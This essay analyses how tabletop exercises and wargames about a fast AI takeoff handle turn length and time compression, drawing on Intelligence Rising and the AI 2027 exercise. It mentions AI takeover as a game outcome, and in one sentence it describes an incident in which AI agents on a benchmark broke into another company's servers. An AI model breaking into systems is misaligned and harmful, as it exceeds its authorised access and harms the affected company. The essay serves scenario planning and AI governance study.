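# Time compression and turn length in exercises that simulate a fast AI takeoff

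## How exercises represent time, and what a fast takeoff is

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which people with assigned roles talk through an imagined emergency, usually with a facilitator. The EA Forum's page *Tabletop exercises* describes the basic kind, in which members of an emergency team work out who would do what. A wargame adds opponents and consequences for the players' decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines it as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. Prussian officers devised the modern form in the 1820s, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations have since adopted it.

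Researchers and officials now use both methods to explore how governments and companies might handle very capable AI. An exercise must fit months or years of imagined events into a few hours of play. The way its designers compress time determines which choices the players get to make and how much they know when they make them.

The players usually represent institutions. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise about competition in AI, they play states and AI developers. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, they play senior US officials advising the president. Some exercises also have a player act as the AI systems. A facilitator runs the session, works out what the players' actions lead to, and announces how much time has passed. Military games often give this work to a team of umpires.

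Play proceeds in turns, which some exercises call rounds or moves. A turn begins with a briefing on the state of the world. The players discuss it within their teams, and often with other teams, and then commit to actions. For example, a company might train a new model and a government might restrict chip exports. The facilitator works out the results using written rules, dice, expert judgement or a mixture of these, then moves the clock forward and starts the next turn with a briefing on what has changed.

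Not every exercise needs to track game time. In *HAIWIRE*, a game about responding to AI incidents, players draw a random incident and respond to a series of complications. A small group can finish in about twenty minutes, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). Game time does matter when an exercise follows a course of events. The UK Ministry of Defence treats elapsed game time as a requirement, because without it players never face the consequences of their decisions.

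### Two clocks and one constraint

Scenario time is time as it passes in the imagined world. Table time is time as it passes for the people in the room. In chess a move has no duration, but in a wargame, as McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, explained to students at the US Naval War College, each move stands for a definite interval of time. The compression ratio relates the two clocks:

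compression ratio = scenario time ÷ table time

If a turn covers three months (about 2,190 hours) and takes 30 minutes to play, the ratio of simulated time to playing time is about 4,400.

Military games have often run far slower. McHugh described a strategic game at the college in which students played heads of government, cabinet members and senior commanders. An hour of play usually stood for a day, a ratio of 24, and three working days of play covered about three weeks. The ratio can also fall below one. In TACSPIEL, an army research game about ground combat, half an hour of fighting took about eight hours to play and document, a ratio of about one sixteenth.

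The people in the room set the limit on all this. They need time to read, argue and decide, and the facilitator needs time to work out results. A session of fixed length therefore holds only so many turns, and

total scenario time = number of turns × scenario time per turn

An afternoon of four hours holds eight half-hour turns. If the story is to cover ten years, each turn has to cover fifteen months. Shorter turns give the players more chances to react, but they soon use up the available table time:

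| Scenario time per turn | Turns needed for ten years | Table time at 30 minutes a turn | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 5 hours | about 17,500 |
| Three months | 40 | 20 hours | about 4,400 |
| One month | 120 | 60 hours | about 1,500 |
| One week | about 520 | about 260 hours | about 340 |

In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the Naval War College, Perla and Markowitz (2009) found the same problem in a game of ordinary war. Their hypothetical game had three strategic decision cycles of 30 days each, with at least an hour of play for each day of fighting, or at least 90 hours in total. They argued that adding staff does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because larger groups coordinate less efficiently.

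Designers have a few options. They can use fixed turns, which always cover the same amount of scenario time, and make them long. They can use variable turns, which can differ in length. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortens its turns as AI progress speeds up. Or they can make a time jump, moving the scenario forward past a period in which the players make no decisions. None of these options is new. McHugh distinguished games that advance in equal steps from games in which the director estimates when the next critical event will come and moves the clock there.

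### How military games choose a turn length

Wargame designers mostly set the length of a turn according to whose decisions the game is about. In the convention a hobby designer describes in *Time, Space, and the Hex*, a turn represents minutes to hours in tactical games, which deal with a single battle; days or weeks in operational games, which deal with a campaign; and months or seasons in strategic games, which deal with a whole war. Within tactical games, turns also represent more time as the units get larger. In the hobby glossary at Pushing Cardboard, a turn represents 30 seconds to a few minutes when each piece is one soldier, 30 to 60 minutes when it is a platoon, and two hours to a day when it is a battalion.

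The convention reflects how long organisations take to make decisions. Perla and Markowitz describe decision-making as a cycle: observe the situation, make sense of it, decide, act, observe again. A soldier under fire completes the cycle in seconds. National leaders take longer, except in a nuclear attack, because they depend on information that staff must first collect, check and pass upward through meetings. They may make routine decisions daily and change the overall course of a war only every few weeks or months. A turn works well when it lasts about one such cycle for the people the players represent. If it is much shorter, the players have nothing new to decide, and if it is much longer, they miss decisions that their real counterparts would have made.

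*Time, Space, and the Hex* describes one of the designer's own games, about the Franco-Prussian battle of Sedan in 1870. Each turn lasts one hour, roughly the time an order took to reach a subordinate commander on foot or horseback. The turn length follows from the lead time, which is the scenario time between a decision and its effect. Lead times can also reveal design errors, such as a division being able to cross France in one weekly turn.

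Some games work at two scales. In *Jutland*, a 1967 board game about the naval war in the North Sea, players move fleets in steps of hours until the fleets meet. They then control individual ships in turns of a few minutes. Perla and Markowitz call the technique telescoping time. Whenever the next operational step is due, the players return briefly to the slower scale to deal with everything else, then resume the battle if it is still going on. Playing a short battle in such detail is practical because most of the war happens outside it.

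### What a fast takeoff is

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or less. It is driven largely by a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. Many writers use the older term "intelligence explosion" for much the same thing.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Better systems add research effort, but further discoveries become harder to make. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, summarise the balance in a number, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one and fades if it is below. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold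 within about a year and a half.

Those conditions are demanding, because experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) emphasises the last kind of obstacle. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that progress cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Even if it does not, growth could still be faster than exponential.

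Forecasters differ widely on how far the process would go. In the model from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, it continues through at least several tenfold gains in algorithms, while Erdil and Barnett, whom the same paper discusses, doubt that it would last beyond one. The early part of the loop already exists. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms. By August, the share was 26%. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need, but are probably getting close. An exercise can leave these questions open, as long as it has a takeoff plausible enough to be worth rehearsing and a way to represent its timing.

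### Two measures of speed

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances than it would without help from AI. The idea comes from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which starts with the time human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then calculates the calendar time with AI speeding up the work. At a multiplier of three, a year's progress takes four months, and at ten it takes about five weeks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a multiplier of three in a forecasting study.

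The multiplier can rise during a single step. For example, a step that would take human researchers four years takes six months if the multiplier is 5 for the first half of the work and 20 for the second. The first half takes almost five months and the second a little over five weeks, so half of the progress comes in the last fifth of the time.

The speed factor is how many times faster an AI system thinks or works than a person doing the same task. A system with a speed factor of 50 gets through about a working week of reasoning in under an hour. The progress multiplier, by contrast, describes how quickly the technology changes, and the two values can differ widely.

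Waiting is the main reason a research project speeds up less than the system doing the thinking. Imagine a ten-week project, with eight weeks spent thinking and writing code and two spent waiting for experiments to finish. A system with a speed factor of 50 cuts the eight weeks to about a day. The two weeks of waiting remain, so the project goes about 4.6 times faster, and even an infinitely fast system could make it at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to a scenario whose "superhuman coder" matches the best engineer at an AI company and is also much faster and cheaper.

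Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also distinguishes the speed of AI systems from the speed of research progress. Its description of powerful AI includes many copies running at high speed, but it counts AI research as automated if those copies can keep progress going at a rate comparable to what human labour would achieve. In principle, then, very fast systems could take over the research without speeding it up. Conversely, a great many systems working in parallel could raise the multiplier even if none were faster than a person.

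An exercise has to represent both the multiplier and the speed factor. The facilitator uses the multiplier to decide how much the technology should improve between turns. The speed factor affects how much an AI system can plan, write or negotiate within a turn.

### Why the usual practice comes under strain

Suppose an exercise opens at today's pace of progress, with three-month turns. That length is reasonable, because a government can pass a measure or a company can train a model in that time. When the progress multiplier reaches ten, each turn contains two and a half years of AI progress at the old pace, and the facilitator has to announce a string of advances that the players had no chance to react to. A rival three months behind the leader is now in effect two and a half years behind. Ord expects a widening gap of this kind to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, so the players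 would surely want to act on it before the turn ended.

To keep progress per turn the same, each turn would have to shrink to about nine days of simulated time. At half an hour per turn, simulating a year would take about twenty hours of play. At a multiplier of 50, each turn would have to cover less than two days.

The important time scale has moved from years to days within one story, so the convention of matching turn length to the level of decision no longer gives a single turn length. Telescoping time helps less than it did in *Jutland*, where only ships in contact needed the fast scale and the fleets' wider movements needed a decision once every few hours of scenario time. In a fast takeoff, the largest decisions, such as whether to pause a training run or hand research over to a new system, may fall in the fastest weeks, and there may be no slower scale to return to.

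The second difficulty is that two kinds of actor work at different speeds. Military games have always had fast and slow participants, but the more senior ones usually decide more slowly: a pilot decides in seconds and a head of government in weeks. A designer can therefore seat the players at one level and let the umpires handle the rest. An AI system with a speed factor of 50 breaks that pattern because it may be both the fastest actor and one at the highest level. In a one-week turn it has the equivalent of 350 days to think, while a cabinet has seven days and some of its decisions then need months to take effect. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their measures beforehand. In the exercise, however, the person playing the AI and the person playing the president have the same half hour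 to decide.

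## Turns of equal length

When every turn covers the same period T, n × T of scenario time has passed after n turns, whatever has happened in the story. A tense turn may still take longer to play than a quiet one. Players can work out the date from the turn number, and once the facilitator has announced the number of turns, they also know how many decisions they have left. Intelligence Rising has used fixed turns since its early versions.

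### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* grew out of a role-play that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. In the early form, according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, each turn stood for two years, players could attempt anything, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Play usually continued until "radically transformative AI" emerged, which the designers define as AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

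The designers added written rules at a workshop in 2019 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). Two teams play states and two play technology companies, usually with two or three people to a team. Each turn, a team chooses two open-ended policy actions, such as offering visas to foreign researchers, nationalising a company or hacking a rival. Separately, it divides its AI research capacity among the projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. The designers capped policy actions at two to make attention scarce, so a US team that uses one on winning an election has only one left that turn.

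All the teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Teams can act in secret, though the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, counts each five or six as a success, and narrates the consequences. A team wins by safely developing a transformative system or by holding a three-point lead for a full turn in military power, cyber power, "soft" power or budget. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops a transformative system without enough safety work.

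CSER puts a standard session at about four hours, including introductions and summaries, and the story often spans 10 to 14 years, or five to seven two-year turns. Ten years is 87,600 hours and 14 years is about 122,600, so the compression ratio is about 22,000 to 31,000. The slides allow about 30 minutes a turn, so the ratio during play is about 35,000, or one simulated month every 75 seconds.

A full game takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three, according to Axios' 2025 article *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Gruetzemacher told the reporter that his team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version, but "it just doesn't work".

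### What the designers have written about turn length

Designers of these exercises have written very little about how much happens between one decision and the next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games of four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years, so a game could cover 4 to 16 years. It lists the game's "sped-up timeline" as a limitation. Transformative AI arrives while politics still looks roughly familiar, because the researchers doubted that anyone could realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100. That limitation concerns how soon transformative AI arrives, and the paper does not discuss how much happens between decisions.

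Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their limitations section covers the absence of start-up companies, events that no designer could foresee, and the similar backgrounds of the facilitators and players, but not turn length. Elsewhere they observe that earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades or centuries to emerge, while AI is taking only months or years. They also report that they deliberately made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, and that this pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. Both remarks are reasons to reconsider a two-year turn.

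Later versions changed much else about the game, but CSER still gives two years as the length of a round. When the game moved online in 2020, it gained formal victory conditions and a simpler technology tree. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing frontier AI, and they excluded games that used it from the 43. CSER lists five versions, from an educational board game to a free-form role-play for senior decision-makers.

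### What equal turns make possible

Turns of equal length help players plan. A team that expects six turns has 12 policy actions to use over 12 years, and it can decide early which to use for recruiting researchers and which for a treaty. Slow projects are easy to schedule, because a factory that takes four years to build is ready two turns after the order. In the reported games, TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, was assumed to have a plant running in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. A team considering a blockade of Taiwan could therefore count the turns until American companies had at least some chips from elsewhere.

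Elections also fall on known dates. In Intelligence Rising, the United States votes every second turn, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling a die, with odds that depend on conditions such as unemployment and unrest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in the turn before an election, US teams sometimes used all their actions on it. After a change of president, the next turn's actions often broke with earlier agreements. Players might not face these problems in a game that slowed to weekly turns once AI research took off, because the game could end before the next election.

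Equal turns also make it easier to compare runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by turn four. Because turn four covers the same stretch of the scenario in every game, a facilitator can check whether the fall came early or late. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes much more closely matched tests, using an exercise from the Long Game Project. The players' moves follow a fixed script, so researchers can change how an AI model judges the results and see what difference that makes. The runs of Intelligence Rising are less closely matched. Facilitators filled in the documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they sometimes resolved the same kind of action differently.

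Fixed turns are also arguably fairer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who helped design the game push the story in particular directions, sometimes without intending to. If turns are fixed, these facilitators cannot also choose when to stop the clock, and so cannot choose which events the players get to respond to.

### A takeoff inside one turn

Suppose a two-year turn begins in January 2029. In April, AI systems at one company reach roughly human level at AI research, and by the end of December they are far beyond it. The teams had already chosen their actions in January. The US team might have used its two actions on chip exports and visas for researchers. The company assigned its research capacity for the whole two years, so it cannot move people to safety work when the first warnings come in June. The next briefing is set in January 2031. By then the nine-month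 takeoff is over and the world has had superhuman AI for a further year.

Each team had two policy actions for the whole period. At 30 minutes a turn, nine months corresponds to about 11 minutes of table time, but the players do not get that time because they make their decisions before the facilitator advances the clock.

If the takeoff straddles the boundary between two turns, the players get one chance to respond partway through. The probability of that is 9/24, or about 38%, if the takeoff is equally likely to begin at any point in a turn. In the other 62% of cases, it begins and ends between two decisions. A designer can't solve this by lining up the turns with the expected date, because the date is too uncertain. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" to mid 2028, from late 2029 just three months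 earlier. In an exercise that opened in January 2027 with two-year turns, that revision would move the milestone from the second turn to the first.

Secret, simultaneous moves make the gap worse. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study in which AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, both sides chose their moves simultaneously because real leaders in a crisis have to anticipate what an opponent will do. That is reasonable when a turn is a short step in a confrontation, but during a two-year turn, governments would learn a great deal about each other and change course many times.

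A long turn can also make a clear lead count as a tie. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that more than one team often achieved radically transformative AI on the final turn, a pattern they call "winners take all". If each turn covers two years, a team that finishes in February 2029 can tie with one that finishes in November 2030. In a fast takeoff, that 21-month lead would probably be decisive. Several developers may still reach radically transformative AI close together, as they did in the games, but finishing on the same turn is poor evidence for this.

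The rules alone could hardly produce a fast takeoff. They contain a feedback loop, since a team that develops a general language model gains an extra unit of research talent. But teams assign talent once a turn, so the new unit starts work the next turn. In Ord's terms, the loop's generation time is fixed at two years. Progress can still speed up as teams collect more talent, but a takeoff within nine months has to come from the facilitator's narration.

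One defence of the design is that the game is mainly for teaching and covers the years leading up to radically transformative AI. Play usually stops when such AI arrives, and a die roll typically decides whether the system was safe. This is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to show players how a race develops. But the game can offer little practice in managing a takeoff, because the die roll takes the place of playing through one.

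Another defence is that a government manages about two major actions in two years. That may well be true of legislation, but a president can order an inspection or a cyberattack within a day, and a company can stop a training run in an afternoon. The limit of two actions makes sense as long as leaders have to divide their attention between AI and everything else, but during a takeoff they would presumably give AI nearly all of it.

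### The price of shorter turns

The obvious response is to keep the turns equal and make them shorter. The average number of turn boundaries that fall within a takeoff is its duration divided by the length of a turn. For a game that covers 12 years, at 30 minutes of play per turn, the cost looks like this:

| Length of each turn | Average chances to respond in a nine-month takeoff | Turns in 12 years | Table time |
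|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.4 | 6 | 3 hours |
| One year | 0.75 | 12 | 6 hours |
| Six months | 1.5 | 24 | 12 hours |
| Three months | 3 | 48 | 24 hours |
| One month | 9 | 144 | 72 hours |

Giving players three chances to respond during the takeoff turns an afternoon of play into at least three full days. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that professional wargames can last more than a week, but also that they take months or even a year to plan and often need a large staff. The takeoff would also fill only an hour and a half of the 24 hours of play. The remaining time would go to the rest of the 12 years, including long periods in which a quarterly decision adds little.

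Cutting the table time per turn doesn't help much either. Fitting 48 turns into three hours would leave less than four minutes for each. The slides for Intelligence Rising give teams ten minutes in the first round just to agree on a strategy and choose their actions.

A designer would also have to rework the many rules that assume a particular turn length. Two policy actions per quarter would give each team 96 over the whole game instead of 12, so attention would no longer be scarce. The designer could instead grant one action a year and let teams save them, which would keep the total at 12 and let a government act several times in a crisis.

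The odds on the dice also need to change. A single six-sided die that succeeds on a five or six gives a one-in-three chance of success per two-year turn. If the facilitator rolled it every quarter, the chance of at least one success in two years would rise to 96%. A quarterly roll that succeeds about 5% of the time, on one face of a twenty-sided die, would keep the two-year chance at one in three. Without these corrections, shorter turns would speed up the technology, and the players would gain much less time to respond than the table indicates.

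### Partial remedies

Some designers divide the turn into phases. The games that Avin and colleagues described had phases for negotiation, private actions, public actions and an update on the state of the world. Phases let players talk before they commit, and can let one team respond to another's public announcement. But no scenario time passes between phases, so nobody can respond to something that happens halfway through the two years. It may also be unclear whether a theft of AI secrets came before or after the deployment it was supposed to prevent.

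The facilitator could assign dates to the phases. A turn with four phases, each covering six months in ten minutes of play, would last 40 minutes, and six such turns would take four hours. Players would then get one or two chances to act during a nine-month takeoff. But the phases would in effect be six-month turns with a third of the usual time to think, and negotiation between teams would probably suffer first.

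Another option is a reaction action, which each team holds back and can use when the facilitator announces a major event in the middle of a turn. Intelligence Rising already has something close to this, since the facilitator may secretly ask each state that has signed a treaty whether it will comply. In almost all the reported games, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. These refusals are only weak evidence that extra chances to decide would change little, because the offer came at the end, when the team had already spent years of scenario time on the race and often had a rival close behind. Teams might have responded differently to an offer nine months earlier, at the first sign of a takeoff.

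Reactions make play less simultaneous. The team that waits sees more than the team that moved first, so players have a reason to hold back. The facilitator also has to decide which events are important enough to interrupt the turn, which brings back the discretion that a fixed clock removed. And one reaction allows only one exchange. If the United States reacts to a breakthrough by cutting off a company's computing power, China can't respond until the next turn unless the facilitator allows a reaction to the reaction.

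Conditional orders would avoid some of this. For example, a team could write in advance that it will shut down its training run if a rival agrees to inspections. Everyone still commits at the same time, and governments practise the advance preparation that Chan and colleagues recommend. But an order covers only events the team thought of, and a takeoff is likely to include others.

The remaining option is to shorten the whole story. The Long Game Project's exercise in *Thumb on the scale* has six turns of one month each. It covers a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what investigators could prove afterwards. Monthly turns suit that subject, and they would also suit a nine-month takeoff. Nine half-hour turns would take four and a half hours, about as long as a game of Intelligence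 Rising, and players would make a decision every month.

In the 43 games, the best chances of a good outcome came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually reached agreements with strict verification. An exercise that opens at the start of the takeoff skips the years in which players could do this. The designer has to decide beforehand who is ahead, which treaties exist and how much safety research the companies have done, and those decisions may matter more than anything the players do. Slow measures are also ruled out, since a chip factory ordered in the first month will not open before the exercise ends. Even a monthly turn becomes too long if the progress multiplier climbs to 50, since each month then contains about four years of progress at the old pace.

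## Turns that shorten as AI progress accelerates

Short turns take up a lot of session time mainly because a designer who wants equal turns has to use short ones throughout the exercise. With variable turns, a session can cover a quiet year in two or three turns and keep the short ones for the takeoff. The designer then needs a way to decide how much simulated time each turn covers. The designer can schedule the lengths before play begins, or give every turn the same amount of AI progress, so that turns shorten as research speeds up. The facilitator can also choose the length each time.

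### Schedules written in advance

The computer game series *Civilization*, in which players lead a people from 4000 BCE to the near future, has for three decades used turns that cover less time as the game advances. Young (2020) explains in *Civilization Part 2* that a turn covers 40 years at the start, 25 in the classical era and one in the modern era. He calculates that equal ten-year turns would give players 350 turns in the ancient era, when they have little to decide, and only 15 in the modern era. Under the actual schedule, a standard game of 460 turns has 75 ancient turns and 190 modern ones.

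Turns take more table time as the simulated time they cover shrinks, and both changes lower the compression ratio. A player with one city early in the game gets through a dozen turns in a minute, but a single turn can take several minutes once that player is running dozens of cities. An AI exercise would probably follow the same pattern, since three days in the middle of a takeoff may need more discussion than four months before it.

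War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025) describes a steeper schedule in *Pacific Strategy*, a US Army War College wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Students play for three days. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second has two turns of a month each, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting in two turns. If students play eight hours a day, the ratio of simulated time to playing time falls from about 550 on the first day to about 180 on the second and 9 on the third.

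A preset schedule works for *Pacific Strategy* because the instructors know what day the war starts. In an AI exercise, the date of the takeoff may depend on the players. If they agree on a pause in the second turn and the schedule switches to weekly turns in the fifth, they will play through week after week in which little happens. *Civilization* has a milder form of this problem. A player who puts everything into science may have muskets in the medieval era, but the turn lengths still follow the schedule.

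### Turns that contain a fixed amount of progress

The second rule ties the clock to the technology:

turn length = progress per turn ÷ progress multiplier

The designer measures progress per turn in the time that researchers would need without help from AI. If each turn contains six months of such progress and takes 30 minutes to play, the results are:

| Progress multiplier | Turn length | Compression ratio |
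|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 4 months | about 5,800 |
| 3 | about 2 months | about 2,900 |
| 10 | about 18 days | about 880 |
| 50 | under 4 days | about 175 |

The multiplier will often change during a turn. The facilitator then adds up the progress month by month and ends the turn when the total reaches six months.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gives multipliers to try this on. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each value holds until the next one, the nine months from January to September 2027 contain 113 months of progress. That makes about 19 turns, or nine and a half hours of play, and two thirds of those turns fall in August and September.

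A designer with four hours has time for only eight turns, so each would have to cover about 14 months of progress. The first turn would run from January to the end of April. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February, and by March the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The players could not respond to either event until May. Under the formula, players make most of their decisions in the weeks with the most research, which may not be the weeks when governments have the most to decide.

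The length of a turn also depends on whether it is measured in algorithmic progress or overall AI progress. In *AI 2027* the multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast as normal. A turn containing six months of overall progress therefore lasts about a month at a multiplier of 10 and about a week at 50, nearly twice as long as in the table.

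A month of research also doesn't always produce the same gain in ability. The scenario gives the example of a field where human researchers would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would hit them after 18 to 37 days. After that, the formula would keep producing very short turns even though the technology had nearly stopped improving. Designers can avoid this by ending each turn when the AI systems reach a capability milestone, such as matching the best human researchers.

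The rule also needs a minimum and a maximum. The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 assigns multipliers of 250 and 2,000 to its last two milestones. With six months of progress per turn, a turn would last about 18 hours at the lower multiplier and just over two hours at the higher one. At the higher one, half an hour of play would cover about two hours of scenario time, and a president could spend the whole turn in one meeting. A turn shorter than a few days is probably useful only to the person playing the AI.

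If the players stop AI research altogether, the turn never ends. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and hold off superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040. An exercise that followed this path would need a maximum turn length of perhaps six months, or a time jump past the calm years.

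### Leaving the length to the facilitator

A facilitator who chooses each turn's length can react to events that no formula includes. The next turn can last a week if a blockade of Taiwan begins while AI research is slow, or half a year if the teams have no urgent business. McHugh's games at the Naval War College already worked similarly when the director moved the clock to the next critical event.

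The drawback is that the facilitator gains power over the outcome. For example, the government has a chance to block a model's release if the turn ends the day before it, but not if the turn ends the day after. One compromise is to set the turn length with the formula and let the facilitator shorten it if they tell the whole room why. The facilitator can still favour one side, but the players can at least object.

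### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs the best-known exercise about a fast takeoff. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. It works for 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, but a commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* said it took more than six. The commenter thought a different game, which lasted an hour and a half, had taught about as much.

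Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario and, in most runs, ends with superintelligence. At the start, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen a copy, and research on both sides is speeding up. The organisers start in April because it is the last point where their forecast feels close to robust. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but expect governments to consider extreme measures afterwards.

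Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one run, writes that each round took 30 minutes and represented "a few months", while the AI's abilities rose at the pace of *AI 2027*. He gives one length for every round and the organisers give none, so the published descriptions do not establish that rounds get shorter as the scenario accelerates.

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, about eight months after the exercise begins. At three months per round, players would reach it in three rounds, which would take an hour and a half of a four-hour session. The remaining time could mean that later rounds cover less than three months each, that the story continues past December, or that briefings take up much of the afternoon.

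The scenario's first five chapters, from "Mid 2025" to "Late 2026", cover about four months each, and every chapter from January 2027 covers one month. The chapters don't get any shorter after that, but the multiplier keeps rising. A four-month chapter at a multiplier of 1.5 contains six months of algorithmic progress. The January 2027 chapter contains three months, the June chapter ten months, and the September chapter more than four years. An exercise that used the chapters as its turns would have a preset schedule, and players would fall behind the technology from about June.

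### What the start date decides

In a variant of the exercise called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and regarded both AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable. The AI side won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and because the game began about nine months before superintelligence, it had little time to catch up in computing power or win over other countries. It also had nothing to offer a leading American company that didn't fear a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could also have played more aggressively.

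In a nine-month game with three-month turns, China makes three decisions. Shorter turns would let the players decide more often, but China would still have only nine months. Treaties, alliances and chip factories take calendar time, so the start date matters more than turn length for the slowest actors.

If turns follow progress, the exercise can start earlier without adding much playing time. Starting nine months sooner, in July 2026, would add about 19 months of progress at the multipliers in *AI 2027*, or just over three turns. This would give China twice as long to act and lengthen play by about an hour and a half. The organisers' reason for starting late, that governments are unlikely to do much before April 2027, also no longer applies in a variant that assumes an alert and capable government.

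Slow actors had similar trouble in Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the exercise. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025, in four rounds over three hours. After the second round, the facilitators announced that American companies had developed AI with general human-level ability. Employees at one AI company had held a successful strike over the use of its technology in farming, but the company could now replace them, and the government ordered it to fire them. One participant concluded that the movement's normal strategies had no time to play out. That may be true of a real takeoff, but the game was so short that any campaign needing three rounds to build support was bound to struggle.

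### The argument for shorter turns

Turns should cover less simulated time as AI progress accelerates if two premises hold. First, players should get a new decision whenever the world has changed enough that they might choose differently, so turns should be spaced by the amount of change rather than by the calendar. Second, more changes each month during a takeoff than before it.

An undated simulation from Contrary Research shows the problem with keeping turns the same length as AI progress accelerates. Each round covers about six months, starting in mid-2026, and each team gets one to three actions per round. If research reached the pace that *AI 2027* gives for September 2027, a year of algorithmic progress every week, a single round would cover about 26 years of algorithmic progress.

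The premise that change speeds up is true of AI research almost by definition, but it is less certain for the people the players represent. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress during June 2027, while the public sees nothing comparable until a cheaper model goes on sale in July. Most officials still underestimate the pace in May, and Britain's government is not informed at all, so little has changed for a British minister in June.

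The premise about spacing doesn't account for whether players can use the extra decisions. If a parliament needs five months to pass a law, it gains nothing from voting on it every four days. The argument is strongest for players who directly control AI systems or the computers they run on, because their orders can take effect within a day.

### Events that follow the calendar

Elections, budgets and construction do not speed up with AI research, or speed up only much later. This is a good reason to keep a calendar, but a calendar doesn't require turns of equal length. The facilitator can write a due date next to every slow measure and check the list whenever the game clock advances.

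In May 2027 of the scenario, for example, the US government requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. If each turn covers six months of progress, turns last about six weeks in May and 18 days in June, so the clearances would arrive in the second or third turn. By then the company has made 14 months of algorithmic progress. Players can see both the delay and the progress made during it if the rules give the delay in months.

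*Civilization* shows the problem with rules that measure delays in turns. A unit of warriors moves about one space per turn whether the turn lasts 40 years or one. Young points out that a scouting trip of 20 turns at the start of the game takes 800 years, and that 120 years can pass between a declaration of war and the first battle. In an AI exercise, the same kind of rule would cause the opposite problem, with construction finishing too quickly late in the game. A chip factory that always took two turns to build would take eight months early in the game and a week at the height of the takeoff.

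As turns get shorter, some random events should become less likely per turn. If the chance of a blockade of Taiwan is 2% a month, the facilitator should roll for it at about 8% in a four-month turn and 1% in an 18-day turn. But the chance that an AI system finds a new way into a rival's network may depend on how much AI work gets done, and could stay the same from turn to turn. Keeping both chances fixed per turn would fill the last weeks of the story with unrelated disasters, while scaling both by calendar time would make the AI systems oddly harmless.

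### What a shrinking turn reveals

If turns follow the formula, players can work out the multiplier from the turn length. When turns drop from two months to 18 days, everyone can infer that the multiplier has risen from 3 to 10. In *AI 2027*, only a small group inside the company and the government would have known this. A player acting as a British minister would learn an American company's secret from the change in turn length, and may start to negotiate or panic because of it.

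Players may also behave differently because they sense that the end is near. This can also happen with equal turns, since players who know the number of turns can save their boldest moves for the last one. But shrinking turns also show players how the technology is advancing.

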